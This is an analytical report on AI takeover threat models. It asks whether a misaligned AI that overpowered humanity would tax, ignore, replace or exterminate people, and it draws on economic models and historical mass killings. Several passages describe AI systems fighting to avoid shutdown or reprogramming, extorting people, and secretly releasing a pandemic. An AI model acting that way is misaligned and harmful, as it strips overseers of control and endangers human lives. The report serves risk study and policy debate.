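*When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines the death of a state as the formal loss of control over foreign policy, so a kingdom that joins a larger country has died even if nobody is hurt. Poland's neighbours finished dividing it among themselves in 1795, but Poles were fighting Russia again in 1831 and 1863, and they regained a state in 1918. In this report's terms, most state deaths are closer to subjugation or peaceful absorption than to the end of a people.

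State deaths can still be terrible for the people involved. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen list forced migration and famine among the possible consequences. A count of dead states doesn't measure how many people suffered these things or how many died, so it is weak evidence for or against mass killing.

Records of who won also don't show whether the winner tried to destroy the loser. Arreguín-Toft codes both the revolt of 1904–05 in German South West Africa, where German forces tried to exterminate the Herero people, and Britain's brief war with Bhutan in 1865 as wins for the stronger side.

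Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that the states most vulnerable to state death are buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. This commitment problem is between the two stronger parties, so the weaker one may be unable to solve it by making concessions to either. People living between two competing AI systems could be in a similar position, even if neither system had a quarrel with them.

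State death has become rare since 1945. Fazal links this to a norm against conquest and warns that violent state death could become common again if a change in the power or preferences of leading states eroded that norm. Its rarity since 1945 therefore depends partly on what strong states have been willing to do.

### How far the record applies to AI

In past wars, the side with far more people and soldiers has not always won, and the end of a state has rarely meant the death of its population. Whether either pattern would hold in a conflict with AI depends on why it held among humans.

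Many strong states that lost chose not to use all their force. American leaders limited the war in Vietnam because they feared that a larger one would bring in China and start a third world war. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, concluded in 1967 that pushing North Vietnam to its breaking point would mean virtual genocide. North Vietnam's survival is therefore much better evidence of what the United States was willing to do than of what it could have done.

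An AI system might also hold back. Mack's mechanism doesn't strictly require voters, since he thought disputes within a ruling elite could have the same effect. A group of AI systems with other uses for its resources might decide that a long war was not worth fighting. But this is less likely if the systems are fighting to avoid being shut down, because then the war is total for them as well. They may also have nowhere to withdraw to. If their data centres are inside human cities, their position is in some ways closer to that of the Rhodesian settlers than to that of the American army in Vietnam.

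Outside powers shaped many of these wars too. The United States pressed the Dutch to settle with Indonesian nationalists by threatening to cut off their Marshall Plan aid, the American money for rebuilding Europe. Humanity as a whole would have no outside power to help it, unless some AI systems took its side. Arreguín-Toft finds that weak sides without outside support were still three times as likely to win mismatched contests as matched ones, so guerrillas can sometimes win without outside help. However, his test looks only at non-combat support for the weaker side, and doesn't measure the effect of a third power that the stronger side is afraid to provoke, as the United States was afraid to provoke China during the Vietnam War.

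A more basic problem is the size of the gap, because a ten-to-one difference in soldiers is little evidence about a conflict with AI. An AI system has no population, so on Arreguín-Toft's measure its strength would be zero and humanity would be the stronger side. Every army on his list was made up of people who needed food and sleep and who could think about as well as their enemies. Arguments for AI takeover suppose an opponent that could copy itself, plan much faster than people and perhaps design weapons they don't have.

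The colonial wars of the late nineteenth century are a somewhat closer comparison, because European armies often had much better weapons than the people they attacked. The stronger side won about four in five of the wars that began between 1850 and 1899. If the later spread of small arms helped weaker sides win more often, a new gap in technology could reverse the trend. Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide, which an opponent with enough sensors and drones might deny them. The historical record is therefore most informative about AI systems in Goldstein's middle range, which are roughly as powerful as humanity, and less informative about systems with a greater advantage.

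Whether defeated peoples survived has depended on what the winners wanted. Arreguín-Toft argues that barbarism can win a war but backfires if the aim is lasting political control, as it did for the French in Algeria. That is a reason for restraint only if the winner wants to govern the people it has beaten.

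## When the stronger side gains by keeping the weaker side alive

A winner that wants crops, taxes or labour from the people it has beaten needs most of them alive. The economist Mancur Olson used this to explain why rulers ever do anything for their subjects, by comparing two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything a village has, because he will be elsewhere at the next harvest and some other bandit would take whatever he left. A stationary bandit controls the village for good. He takes only part of the crop each year, because if he took everything, the villagers would have no seed and no reason to plant. He also keeps other bandits away, because anything they stole would reduce his own future income.

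Olson called this kind of stake in other people's output an "encompassing interest". Suppose a people would produce 100 a year untaxed, and that output falls by one for each percentage point of tax. At a tax of 50 percent, they produce 50 and the ruler collects 25. At 80 percent, they produce 20 and he collects only 16, and at 100 percent he collects nothing. A ruler who cares only about his income therefore sets the tax at 50 percent. He wants his subjects alive and working, even though he leaves them with 25 instead of the 100 they would have without him.

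The ruler in this argument need not be human. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies it to a misaligned superintelligence, drawing on Olson (1993) and McGuire and Olson (1996). Thompson argues that such a system would often take far less than everything, even if it cared nothing for people and they could not resist it.

### Punishment and rival AIs

In Thompson's running example, an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy or steal it.

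Thompson first considers a world where governments can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it or cutting off its computing power. The threat works only if people would lose less by punishing the AI than by tolerating the theft. If they would lose 10 from a theft and 6 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, they will tolerate the theft, and an AI that foresees this will steal.

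Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. An AI that steals everything gains a lot once and then loses its producers, so it may do better to take less and keep them. He calls this a "market for theft".

This protects people only if the rivals are competing for people rather than territory and at least one of them would take less. The rivals on either side of Fazal's buffer states were competing for territory, so having two rivals made those states less safe.

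### When a single ruler taxes and when it plunders

If one AI rules everywhere, or the rivals collude, people have nowhere to go. Thompson gives the AI a choice between taxing and plundering. Taxing brings in T every period. Plundering brings in S at once, but only s in each later period, because people have lost their equipment or their reason to work. The AI values income one period away at δ times income now, so δ close to 1 means a patient ruler. Taxing is at least as good as plundering if

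T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the ruler gives up today by taxing instead of plundering. The left-hand side is what it would lose in the next period by plundering today, discounted for its impatience.

Suppose S = 10, T = 3 and s = 1. The condition is then 9δ ≥ 7, so the ruler taxes if δ is at least about 0.78. A ruler with δ = 0.9 values taxation at 30 and plunder at 19. A ruler with δ = 0.5 values taxation at 6 and plunder at 11, and therefore plunders.

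Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But a system that expects a newer model to replace it next year has only a short future to protect, however long its files might last. Olson's stationary bandit also behaves like a roving one if he expects to lose the village soon.

Thompson warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term may backfire, since a short-sighted ruler plunders. Saklakov, however, finds that a very short-sighted system would not attempt a takeover at all. Both could be right, because short-sightedness may make a takeover less likely but its consequences worse.

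Life under a patient ruler could still be grim. Thompson accepts that the AI might in effect own people, and he expects a patient ruler to give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them. That is subjugation, and it protects people only if the ruler expects to get more from them than it uses to support them. A ruler with no other motive would have a reason to raise children, who will work later, but no reason to feed people who will never work again.

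### Trade on credit

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AI systems have weak claims on the same people. Taxing makes no sense for such a system, but people can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc must then pay for it before anyone makes it. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

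The AI pays in advance if the zinc, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much as whatever else it could do with its effort. If the zinc is worth 5 on delivery and the alternative is worth 4, the AI pays if it values a delayed benefit at least 80% as much as an immediate one. Otherwise, in Thompson's model, it ignores people and they live at subsistence level.

Thompson treats humanity as a single player, but billions of people would have to coordinate to hold back production, and anyone with a surplus would be a target. The model also assumes that an AI that ignores people leaves them on their land, but an AI that wants the land itself has no reason to wait for the zinc.

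Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is also impatient. He derives this from a model in which the AI always gains something from human production.

### A ruler that can replace its subjects

Thompson's rulers can trade, tax, skim, steal or ignore, but they cannot clear people off the land and replace them with machines. Adding this option to the single-ruler case changes the effect of patience.

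Suppose that removing the people and building the machines costs 15, and that the ruler recovers 10 by seizing what the people have, for a net cost of 5. From the next period on, the machines yield 4 per period, compared with 3 from taxing people. The three policies are then worth the following amounts to the ruler.

| Patience (δ) | Plunder | Tax | Replace | Best for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
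| 0.5 | 11 | 6 | −1 | Plunder |
| 0.85 | 15.7 | 20 | 17.7 | Tax |
| 0.99 | 109 | 300 | 391 | Replace |

With these numbers, the ruler neither plunders nor replaces people only if its patience is between about 0.78 and 0.89. Below that range it plunders them, and above it, it replaces them. Raising the net cost of replacement from 5 to 50 moves the upper limit to about 0.98 but doesn't remove it, because a sufficiently patient ruler will pay any one-off cost to replace people with machines that yield more per period. If machines yield only 2, a ruler who would otherwise tax people never replaces them, however patient it is.

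The fate of the weaker side depends less on the ruler's patience than on whether the ruler has a better use for the resources that keep them alive. They could still survive if there is room for both people and machines, because the ruler can then collect income from both. A ruler unsure whether its machines will keep working may also want to keep some people as insurance, since it can't undo an extermination. The ruler could also replace people without killing them, by expelling them or keeping them from having children.

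Thompson gives the economic principle of comparative advantage as a reason to think people would stay useful. Suppose an hour of the AI's computing can produce either 10 kilos of zinc or engineering work worth 50 kilos of zinc, while an hour of human labour produces 1 kilo of zinc. The AI is ten times better at making zinc, but it should still do the engineering and leave the zinc to people.

This works if the AI gives up nothing to keep the worker. Suppose the land and energy that sustain the worker for an hour could run another hour of computing. The AI then gains 50 by taking them and loses 1. The economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that most people may keep well-paid jobs. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that Smith accepts this exception. If energy can be turned into computing, it could be advantageous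 to starve people to make more AI.

### Mitochondria and horses

Very unequal partners can live together for a long time. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, have survived inside their hosts even though most of their genes have moved to the hosts' nuclei. Farm animals have lived with people for thousands of years. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction.

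He gives two examples of what happens when the stronger side no longer needs the weaker one. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired a chemical pathway that made its mitochondrion unnecessary, and then lost the mitochondrion altogether. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

Neither example shows how likely this is with AI. Horses could not own land, threaten their owners or negotiate. Their decline shows how far a population can fall when it stops being useful, but it is a poor example of extinction because horses didn't die out. Some people still wanted them for reasons other than work.

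### How much an AI has to need people

Mohseni also models when people would stay at least as well off as they were before AI, even if the AI did not care about them. The model divides one unit of resources between humans and an AI. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

An AI that keeps everything and works alone produces θ. If it gives people a share x and keeps their help, it produces 1 − x. It therefore gives up at most 1 − θ. If people can also do it damage worth a fraction γ of its full output when bargaining fails, refusing a deal leaves it with only θ − γ, and it will give up to 1 − θ + γ. Let x_h be the share people need to match their position before AI. They can reach it only if

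x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The share of resources people need to be as well off as before falls as AI makes resources more productive. In Mohseni's formula, people need a third of the resources if these become three times as productive in human hands, and a tenth if they become ten times as productive.

| Case | Share people need | θ | γ | Most the AI will give | Could people match their position before AI? |
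|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs people for half its output | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| AI is nearly independent | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| Nearly independent, but resources are ten times as productive | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| AI is fully independent and people can't harm it | Above 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

(A "yes" also requires that the AI will give enough to sustain the human labour and institutions it relies on. Mohseni's own illustration puts this at 0.05.)

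People could be worse off than before AI and still be far from extinction. In the second case they could get almost a fifth of all resources, which by Mohseni's measure leaves them with about 71 percent of their former welfare. That would be a terrible loss for many. The model has no threshold below which people die. Even if a fully independent AI offers them nothing, they still have whatever they can keep when bargaining fails, which may be a great deal or very little.

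The condition does not include the AI's raw capability. A system a thousand times more productive gains a thousand times more both from human help and from working alone, so the share it is willing to give stays the same. Capability matters indirectly, because Mohseni assumes that more capable systems will need people less and that any damage people can do will shrink relative to what the systems produce. The model does not establish either assumption, and an AI could be very capable and still depend for years on people who run mines, chip factories and power stations.

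Meeting the condition does not guarantee a good deal either. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working, or what they could get without a deal, whichever is more. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62.3 percent of them, but bargaining produced one without the AI caring about people in only 36.8 percent. He warns that these figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

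An AI may also need some people and not others. If several groups can supply what it needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. This elite stays better off than before until the AI is 92 percent independent. The other 95 percent, whom he assumes to be weaker bargainers with more to lose, already need the AI to care about them by the time it is 50 percent independent. So even if an AI needed engineers for decades, it might not need everyone else.

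Once an AI is fully independent and safe from human attack, only concern for people could make it leave them as well off as before. Mohseni finds that if the AI's goals are insatiable, this concern must approach complete alignment as the AI grows more capable. He calls goals insatiable if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people. He admits that an AI's goals may not be like this. If human productivity rises as fast as AI capability, the required concern levels off below complete alignment.

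Concern for people might also be hard to sustain among competing AI systems. Suppose that systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and that caring systems give a third of theirs to people. If overseers catch half of the selfish systems and confiscate half of what each caught system has, selfish systems lose only a quarter of their resources on average. They then multiply faster than caring systems and become more common. Developers could prevent this by detecting more selfish systems or punishing them more severely.

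### Giving AI systems property and contracts

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose making peace more valuable while AI systems still want things from people. They start from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and leaves it with 0. Each side does better by attacking, whether its opponent is peaceful (5 rather than 3) or hostile (1 rather than 0), although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

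Under current law, they argue, humans and AI systems would be in roughly this position. A company owns its AI system and will want to shut it down or reprogram it if the system's goals differ from the company's. Either would stop the system from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Threatening further punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down or reprogrammed.

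Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A system might sell a cancer treatment in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and billions of them over many years could make peace worth far more than victory. A system with property also has something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it. A promise not to switch AI systems off would not solve the problem, because people could break it later. A contract between the two sides not to destroy each other would also fail, because nobody would be left to sue if one of them broke it.

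If future trade is worth an extra 4 to each side in the numerical example, peace is worth 7, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Each side still does better to attack if it expects the other to attack, so rights would make peace possible but not certain.

Mohseni replies that the rights work only while trade is worth more to the AI than defection. If the extra value of trade falls from 4 to 1, peace is worth 4 to the AI, less than the 5 it would get from a surprise attack. He expects the gains from trade to disappear as AI systems stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could keep trade going longer than many expect. But they set aside the most capable systems, which, in words that Mohseni quotes, "may simply not need anything from humans".

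Courts and police could still protect people by making attackers lose more, which raises γ in Mohseni's condition. But someone has to enforce the law against very powerful AI systems. If the enforcers are other AI systems, people's protection depends on those systems' goals.

### Whether an AI that needs nothing would bother to harm anyone

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) also supports legal rights for AI systems. Barnett expects misaligned systems to appear before any of them can take over the world, and thinks that a chance to pursue their goals openly would give them less reason to deceive people. In the discussion below the post, he argues that people might remain safe even after their labour had lost its value, because killing them would become easier but also "less important". Hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today, but if they controlled the world's major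 governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

A side that has lost all its influence is no longer a rival or a threat, so Goldstein's reasons for a preventive war no longer apply to it. This is a good objection to the idea that a wider gap in power always puts the weaker side in more danger.

But being harmless doesn't protect people whose land someone else wants. Barnett acknowledges that people kill wild animals by clearing forests, even though they have no quarrel with the animals. He thinks humans would fare better because they can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt norms against harming weaker agents, since each system could one day be obsolete. That reason is weaker if the systems can tell humans from outdated AI and write a rule that protects only outdated AI.

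Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett, objects that a negotiated settlement may amount to extortion. As the AI systems stand to lose less from a war, they can demand more for not starting one. Eventually they might offer people a painless death in return for not resisting. Both sides would prefer this to a war, so it would count as a settlement in Fearon's model. Byrnes adds that an AI might gain from secretly releasing a pandemic, without any negotiation, even if it could never openly threaten to release one.

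Barnett answers that even under extortion, people would probably be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI systems would create so much wealth. He thinks people could still have a comfortable retirement, though he admits he has not fully defended this. In Mohseni's model, a richer economy reduces the share people need, but it doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to let them have it.

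Mohseni partly agrees with Barnett. If an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, people can live as they did before even if bargaining fails. He also agrees that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who wanted only goods to consume. But people who also want the power to correct the AI are harder to satisfy, because correction could stop it from achieving its goal. An AI with insatiable goals will also want the land, energy and materials that people depend on, even if it has no use for the people.

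## When the stronger side has set out to destroy the weaker

A stronger side that has no use for a people may ignore them. To eliminate them, it has to decide to clear them from a territory, and it may have to continue the effort for years. The economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) open an early version of *Strategic Mass Killings* with Thomas Jefferson's warning that if the United States ever had to fight a tribe, it would not stop "till that tribe is exterminated, or driven beyond the Mississippi".

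Surrender is more likely to stop brutality meant to win a war than an attempt to eliminate a people. The British, for example, let Boer families out of the camps after the guerrillas made peace in 1902. A side that wants a territory without its people gains much less from their surrender, since they are still there. But an army that sets out to force a surrender may end up trying to get rid of the population.

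### Killing people to avoid sharing with them

The published version of the model, by Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), explains why a group that has won power in a country might kill people who could work and pay taxes.

The winners control the government's income, which comes from two sources. Taxes rise with the number of people working, while money from oil, gas or diamonds needs few workers. The winners also have to share some of this income with the losers, perhaps because they fear another rebellion or because foreign governments insist on it. In the 2010 version, the losers' minimum share of revenue is λ times their share of the population, where λ runs from 0 (they get nothing) to 1 (they get a fully proportional share). If the winners kill M people, they keep

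(1 − λ(L − M)/(N − M)) × (T(N − M) + E),

where N is the original population, L is the size of the losing group, T is the tax each person pays and E is the income from natural resources. Killing reduces the share that goes to the losers, but it also reduces taxes.

Suppose there are 60 winners and 40 losers, and each person pays a tax of 1.

| Resource income (E) | Fairness required (λ) | Winners keep if they kill nobody | Winners keep if they kill all 40 |
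|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 80 | 60 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 120 | 110 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 102 | 110 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 200 | 210 |

If nobody can stop them, the winners gain by exterminating the losers whenever λ exceeds the share of revenue that comes from taxes. The losers are therefore in more danger in a country that gets its revenue from oil than in one that gets it from taxing people's work. The middle rows show that making the winners treat the losers better, without protecting the losers' lives, can make killing them profitable.

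In this model, the winners gain from a massacre only if it is large enough. In the last row, they lose slightly if they kill fewer than ten people, break even at ten and gain if they kill more. They will therefore kill either nobody or as many people as they can before foreign armies step in. They would kill nobody if the armies would step in before ten people died, and twenty if the armies would wait until twenty had died.

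Large groups in power have more to gain from killing than small ones. If the winners in the last row had only 40 members and the losers had 60, the winners would have to kill more than 40 people before they gained anything. A minority that expects a massacre if it loses will fight harder.

In this model, winners that could leave their subjects with nothing (λ = 0) would never kill them, because the winners would already have everything. But the model assumes that survivors take nothing from the winners except a share of the revenue. If the winners also want the land the survivors live on, λ can't be zero while anyone is alive.

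Esteban and colleagues count mass killings in 50 of the 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, and in none of the 23 wars between states. They argue that wars between states differ because the countries don't share a budget, so one gains less from shrinking the other's population. They use the example of Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began killing civilians in 2003. At the time, Sudan's oil income was growing, elections seemed likely, and foreign governments seemed unlikely to intervene quickly. Estimates of the deaths range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people had to leave their homes.

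Their statistical results, for countries and for ethnic groups, support the link between natural resources and mass killing. They provide less support for the idea that governments choose killing over expulsion, because the model treats the two as the same. The model can explain why a government would want a group gone, but not why it would kill people instead of driving them over a border.

### Wanting land but not labour

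The historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished settlers, who want to replace the local population, from colonists who want to live off it. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, Wolfe argues that other kinds of colonialism preserve the society they exploit, while settlers want the land itself, permanently. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) concludes that settler colonialism is "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal".

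Wolfe counts assimilation as a form of elimination. In an interview with The Pinky Show, he describes it as getting rid of Indigenous people by turning them into settlers. His theory is therefore mainly about whether a people keeps its land and continues to exist as a people, and much less about how many of them will live.

In the United States, white Americans generally counted the child of an enslaved Black mother as enslaved, which gave slaveholders more workers. Rules about Native ancestry tended to work the other way, so that people with mixed ancestry could lose their Native status and with it their claim to land. Wolfe explains the difference by what white people wanted from each group, which was labor from Black people and land from Native people.

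Wolfe's division between land and labour has exceptions. In a 2013 article in the *American Indian Culture and Research Journal*, he writes that colonists generally begin by trying to persuade the local people to work for them. Some industries, such as Spanish mining in the Andes and cattle farming in Australia, continued to rely on that labour. Settlers can also want land in one district and workers in a neighbouring one.

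### Killing as a leader's plan

Both of these accounts treat the stronger side largely as a group with a common interest. In *Final Solutions*, the political scientist Benjamin Valentino (2013) puts more weight on its leaders. He argues that a few powerful leaders usually start a mass killing as a means to a political or military end, often without active support from the wider society. He considers ethnic hatred, undemocratic government and social breakdown much less important causes than most people do.

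Gregory Stanton's review of the book describes this as a rational choice by elites who want to gain or keep power and believe that someone threatens their dominance. That belief may be wildly wrong. "Rational" here describes how leaders match means to ends, which they can do carefully even when the victims pose no threat.

The title *Final Solutions* refers to Valentino's claim that leaders usually turn to mass killing after less violent policies have failed or come to seem impractical. If he is right, a study of a historical case should examine what the leaders tried before they began killing and why they gave it up.

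### Carthage

By 201 BC, Rome had beaten Carthage, a trading city in what is now Tunisia, in two long wars. Rome could have tried to destroy the city then, but it made peace. *The First Genocide* (Kiernan, 2004) cites an ancient account in which a friend of the victorious general had told the Senate that it was right and useful "not to exterminate whole races".

About fifty years later the Senate demanded hostages and all the city's weapons, and the Carthaginians handed them over. Rome then ordered them to pull down their city and rebuild it further inland, and they refused and fought. This was a commitment problem, because each concession left the Carthaginians easier to attack and nothing stopped Rome from asking for more.

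The siege of Carthage ended in 146 BC with Roman soldiers killing people from house to house. The ancient geographer Strabo put the city's population at 700,000, which one modern historian considers impossible; he suggests 200,000. World History Encyclopedia's *Genocide in the Ancient World* cites another estimate of about 100,000, and says that the Romans sold between 30,000 and 50,000 survivors as slaves. Kiernan cites an estimate of over 55,000 survivors. Depending on which figures are used, between about a twentieth and more than half of the population survived. Hostile sources also shaped the story. The archaeologist Eve MacDonald told Smithsonian Magazine that Rome's leaders never wanted anyone to see the Carthaginians as real people.

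Historians disagree about whether Rome feared Carthage. Some point to the remains of ship sheds and naval supplies there, while others doubt that the city was a serious threat by the 150s BC. *A Tale of Three Cities* (2023) interprets the destruction as a warning to others who might revolt, and says that some Romans had decided on it before they had a pretext. This fits Valentino's account well, but because Rome and Carthage had no common budget, it fits the sharing model badly.

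Rome destroyed Carthage and its community, but not everyone who shared its culture. The Romans stopped killing when the city fell, because they could profit from selling the captives without letting Carthage exist again. They also spared seven towns in the region, and people in North Africa went on speaking the Carthaginians' language for centuries.

### The Dzungars

The Dzungars, a confederation of Mongol herders in what is now northern Xinjiang, ran the last nomadic empire that could threaten China. China's Qing dynasty fought them on and off from the 1680s and conquered them in 1755. The Qianlong emperor at first planned to keep them as subjects under four khans, but one of their leaders, Amursana, wanted to rule all the Dzungars and rebelled.

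The emperor then ordered his generals to massacre the rebels. He complained that earlier campaigns had been too lenient and that there would be more trouble if his troops withdrew again. His reasoning is close to Powell's account of war. Defeat had not made the Dzungars' promises believable, and guarding the steppe for ever would have been expensive.

The nineteenth-century Qing scholar Wei Yuan put the Dzungar population at about 600,000 before the conquest. By his account, smallpox killed about 40 percent (240,000 people), the army killed 30 percent (180,000), and 20 percent fled to Russia or the Kazakhs, which would leave roughly 60,000. His numbers are rough, and he was born decades after the conquest. Times Higher Education's *The final steppe for Qianlong* (2006), a review of a modern history of the conquest, says only that tens, if not hundreds, of thousands of Mongols died.

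Qing soldiers mainly targeted young Dzungar men. They gave many women, children and old people to Manchu and Mongol troops as bondservants, and the survivors could not keep their old names or titles. Brophy (2023), in *The Qing Extermination of the Zünghars*, describes the result as the destruction of Dzungar society. The Qing then brought in Chinese, Muslim and Manchu settlers to farm and guard the land.

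Some Qing commanders were reluctant. The emperor punished two for occupying land while letting its people escape, and two more for lacking zeal. His orders mattered a great deal, as Valentino would expect, but so did his ability to make his commanders obey them, and a ruler with an army of machines might not have to overcome such reluctance.

The killing ended when no organised Dzungar force was left. In 1771 the Torghuts, a closely related people who had been living on the Volga, arrived in the region after a disastrous migration, and the same emperor gave them land there. He seems to have wanted to remove a political rival more than to rid the steppe of everyone who shared the Dzungars' language and religion.

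### Aboriginal Tasmanians

British colonists settled in Tasmania, an island south of the Australian mainland, in 1803. Most estimates of its Aboriginal population at that time range from 3,000 to 8,000, though some are higher. In the 1820s settlers spread over the grasslands with huge flocks of sheep. They had convicts to do their work and little use for Aboriginal labour, so this case fits Wolfe's theory best.

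Fighting over the land killed between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people and more than 200 colonists. The governor, George Arthur, declared martial law in 1828, and in 1830 he sent about 2,200 soldiers and settlers across the island in a line to drive Aboriginal people out of the settled districts. They captured only two people, but a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the remaining groups to give themselves up. The government sent about 200 people to Flinders Island, off the northern coast. Most of them died there, many from respiratory disease, and only 47 were left when the settlement closed in 1847.

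Historians still argue about whether this was genocide in the legal sense. Settlers called openly for extermination, but the government in London did not. In 1830 the minister for the colonies warned that the disappearance of the Aboriginal people would permanently stain Britain's reputation. Arthur's policy was removal, which counts as elimination under the definition used here, whatever he hoped would happen to the people he removed. The shooting stopped largely because almost no Aboriginal people were left on the land that settlers wanted.

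When Truganini, an Aboriginal woman from south-east Tasmania, died in 1876, newspapers and officials wrongly called her the last of her people. Fanny Cochrane Smith, an Aboriginal woman born on Flinders Island, lived until 1905 and had eleven children. Other families descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait. Tasmania has a large Aboriginal community today. For generations, the story of extinction made it easier for governments to deny that Aboriginal Tasmanians had any claim to land or recognition.

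### The Moriori after 1835

The Moriori live on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Around 1,700 of them lived there in 1835, when about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship. The newcomers had lost their own land in wars on the mainland and were looking for somewhere safer.

The Moriori outnumbered the newcomers, but the newcomers had guns, and Moriori law had forbidden killing for centuries. At a council, some younger men argued for resistance, but the elders decided to keep the law and offer to share the islands. The newcomers attacked before they received the offer, killed about 200 to 300 people and enslaved the rest. They also stopped Moriori from marrying one another. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were alive, and most of the others had died of disease, overwork and despair.

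The newcomers wanted the Moriori to work for them, but the Moriori population still fell by about 94 percent in 27 years. Needing a weaker side's labour therefore doesn't always lead the stronger side to preserve it. An owner who needs a few workers this year may do nothing to help their people survive another generation. The Moriori case is also strong evidence that refusing to fight doesn't reliably protect a people, at least when the stronger side wants their land.

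No leader had a plan comparable to the Qianlong emperor's, and the attackers saw themselves as taking possession of land according to their own customs. A government official ended the enslavement in 1863, and most of the newcomers later went back to the mainland. Tommy Solomon, who died in 1933, had children, and other Moriori families also survived, although New Zealanders long described him as the last Moriori. About a thousand people now identify as Moriori, and the New Zealand parliament passed a law in 2021 to settle their historical claims.

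### The Herero and Nama

German settlers in South West Africa, now Namibia, wanted the cattle and pasture of the Herero people. In January 1904 the Herero revolted and killed more than 100 settlers. The Herero numbered perhaps 80,000, but estimates run from 40,000 to 100,000 because nobody had counted them. About 20,000 Nama lived further south, and many joined the war that October.

The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed destroying the Herero because the colony needed them as herders and labourers. Berlin put General Lothar von Trotha in charge of the war instead. In August, Trotha's troops defeated the Herero at Waterberg, drove them into the Omaheke, a nearly waterless region, and blocked the way back to the wells. The Herero had lost the war by October, but Trotha would not accept their surrender. He announced that month that his soldiers would shoot any Herero man found in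 German territory, armed or not, and would drive away the women and children.

Leaders in Berlin overruled him in December. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, argued that the order was un-Christian, impractical, bad for the colony's economy and damaging to Germany's reputation. The army then took the survivors prisoner and put them to work in camps, where, by the army's own figures, nearly half of them died. The government closed the camps in 1908. A count in 1911 found about 15,000 Herero and just under 10,000 Nama. Some Herero had escaped across the desert into British territory. Both peoples live in Namibia today.

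The settlers' need for labour gave officials a reason to end the extermination order, but it did not make them treat the prisoners well enough for them to survive. Valentino's account explains the order better than Wolfe's, because a general chose a policy that many of the colonists had an economic reason to oppose.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Use for survivors' labour | Main aim | Outside protection | Escape |
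|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carthage | Sale as slaves | Remove an old rival and frighten others | None | None once the siege closed |
| Dzungars | Some, as bondservants | Prevent another revolt | Refuge in Russia for some | Open steppe |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Very little | Pasture | Warnings from London | None |
| Moriori | Yes, as slaves | Land and safety | None until 1863 | None |
| Herero and Nama | Yes, for settlers | End the revolt, take land and cattle | Refuge in British territory for some | Mostly through desert |

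In every case the stronger side either wanted the land or feared what the survivors might do later, and no outside power was willing to fight for the victims. The other conditions varied more. Tasmania was the only case where the stronger side had almost no use for the people it was removing. Elsewhere the victims' labour had some value, which helps to explain why so many became slaves or forced labourers instead of dying at once.

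Disease also caused many of the deaths. It probably killed more Dzungars than the army did, and it killed most of the people the government sent to Flinders Island. So the stronger side killed fewer people with weapons than the death tolls suggest, though captivity, hunger and exile made people far more likely to fall ill.

These five cases cannot show how dangerous the conditions are, because this section includes only cases in which the weaker side came close to destruction. Suppose 100 peoples had met all the conditions in the table, and stronger neighbours had destroyed five of them. Anyone who studied only those five would find the conditions in every case, even though the risk was 5 percent.

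### When the killing did not follow

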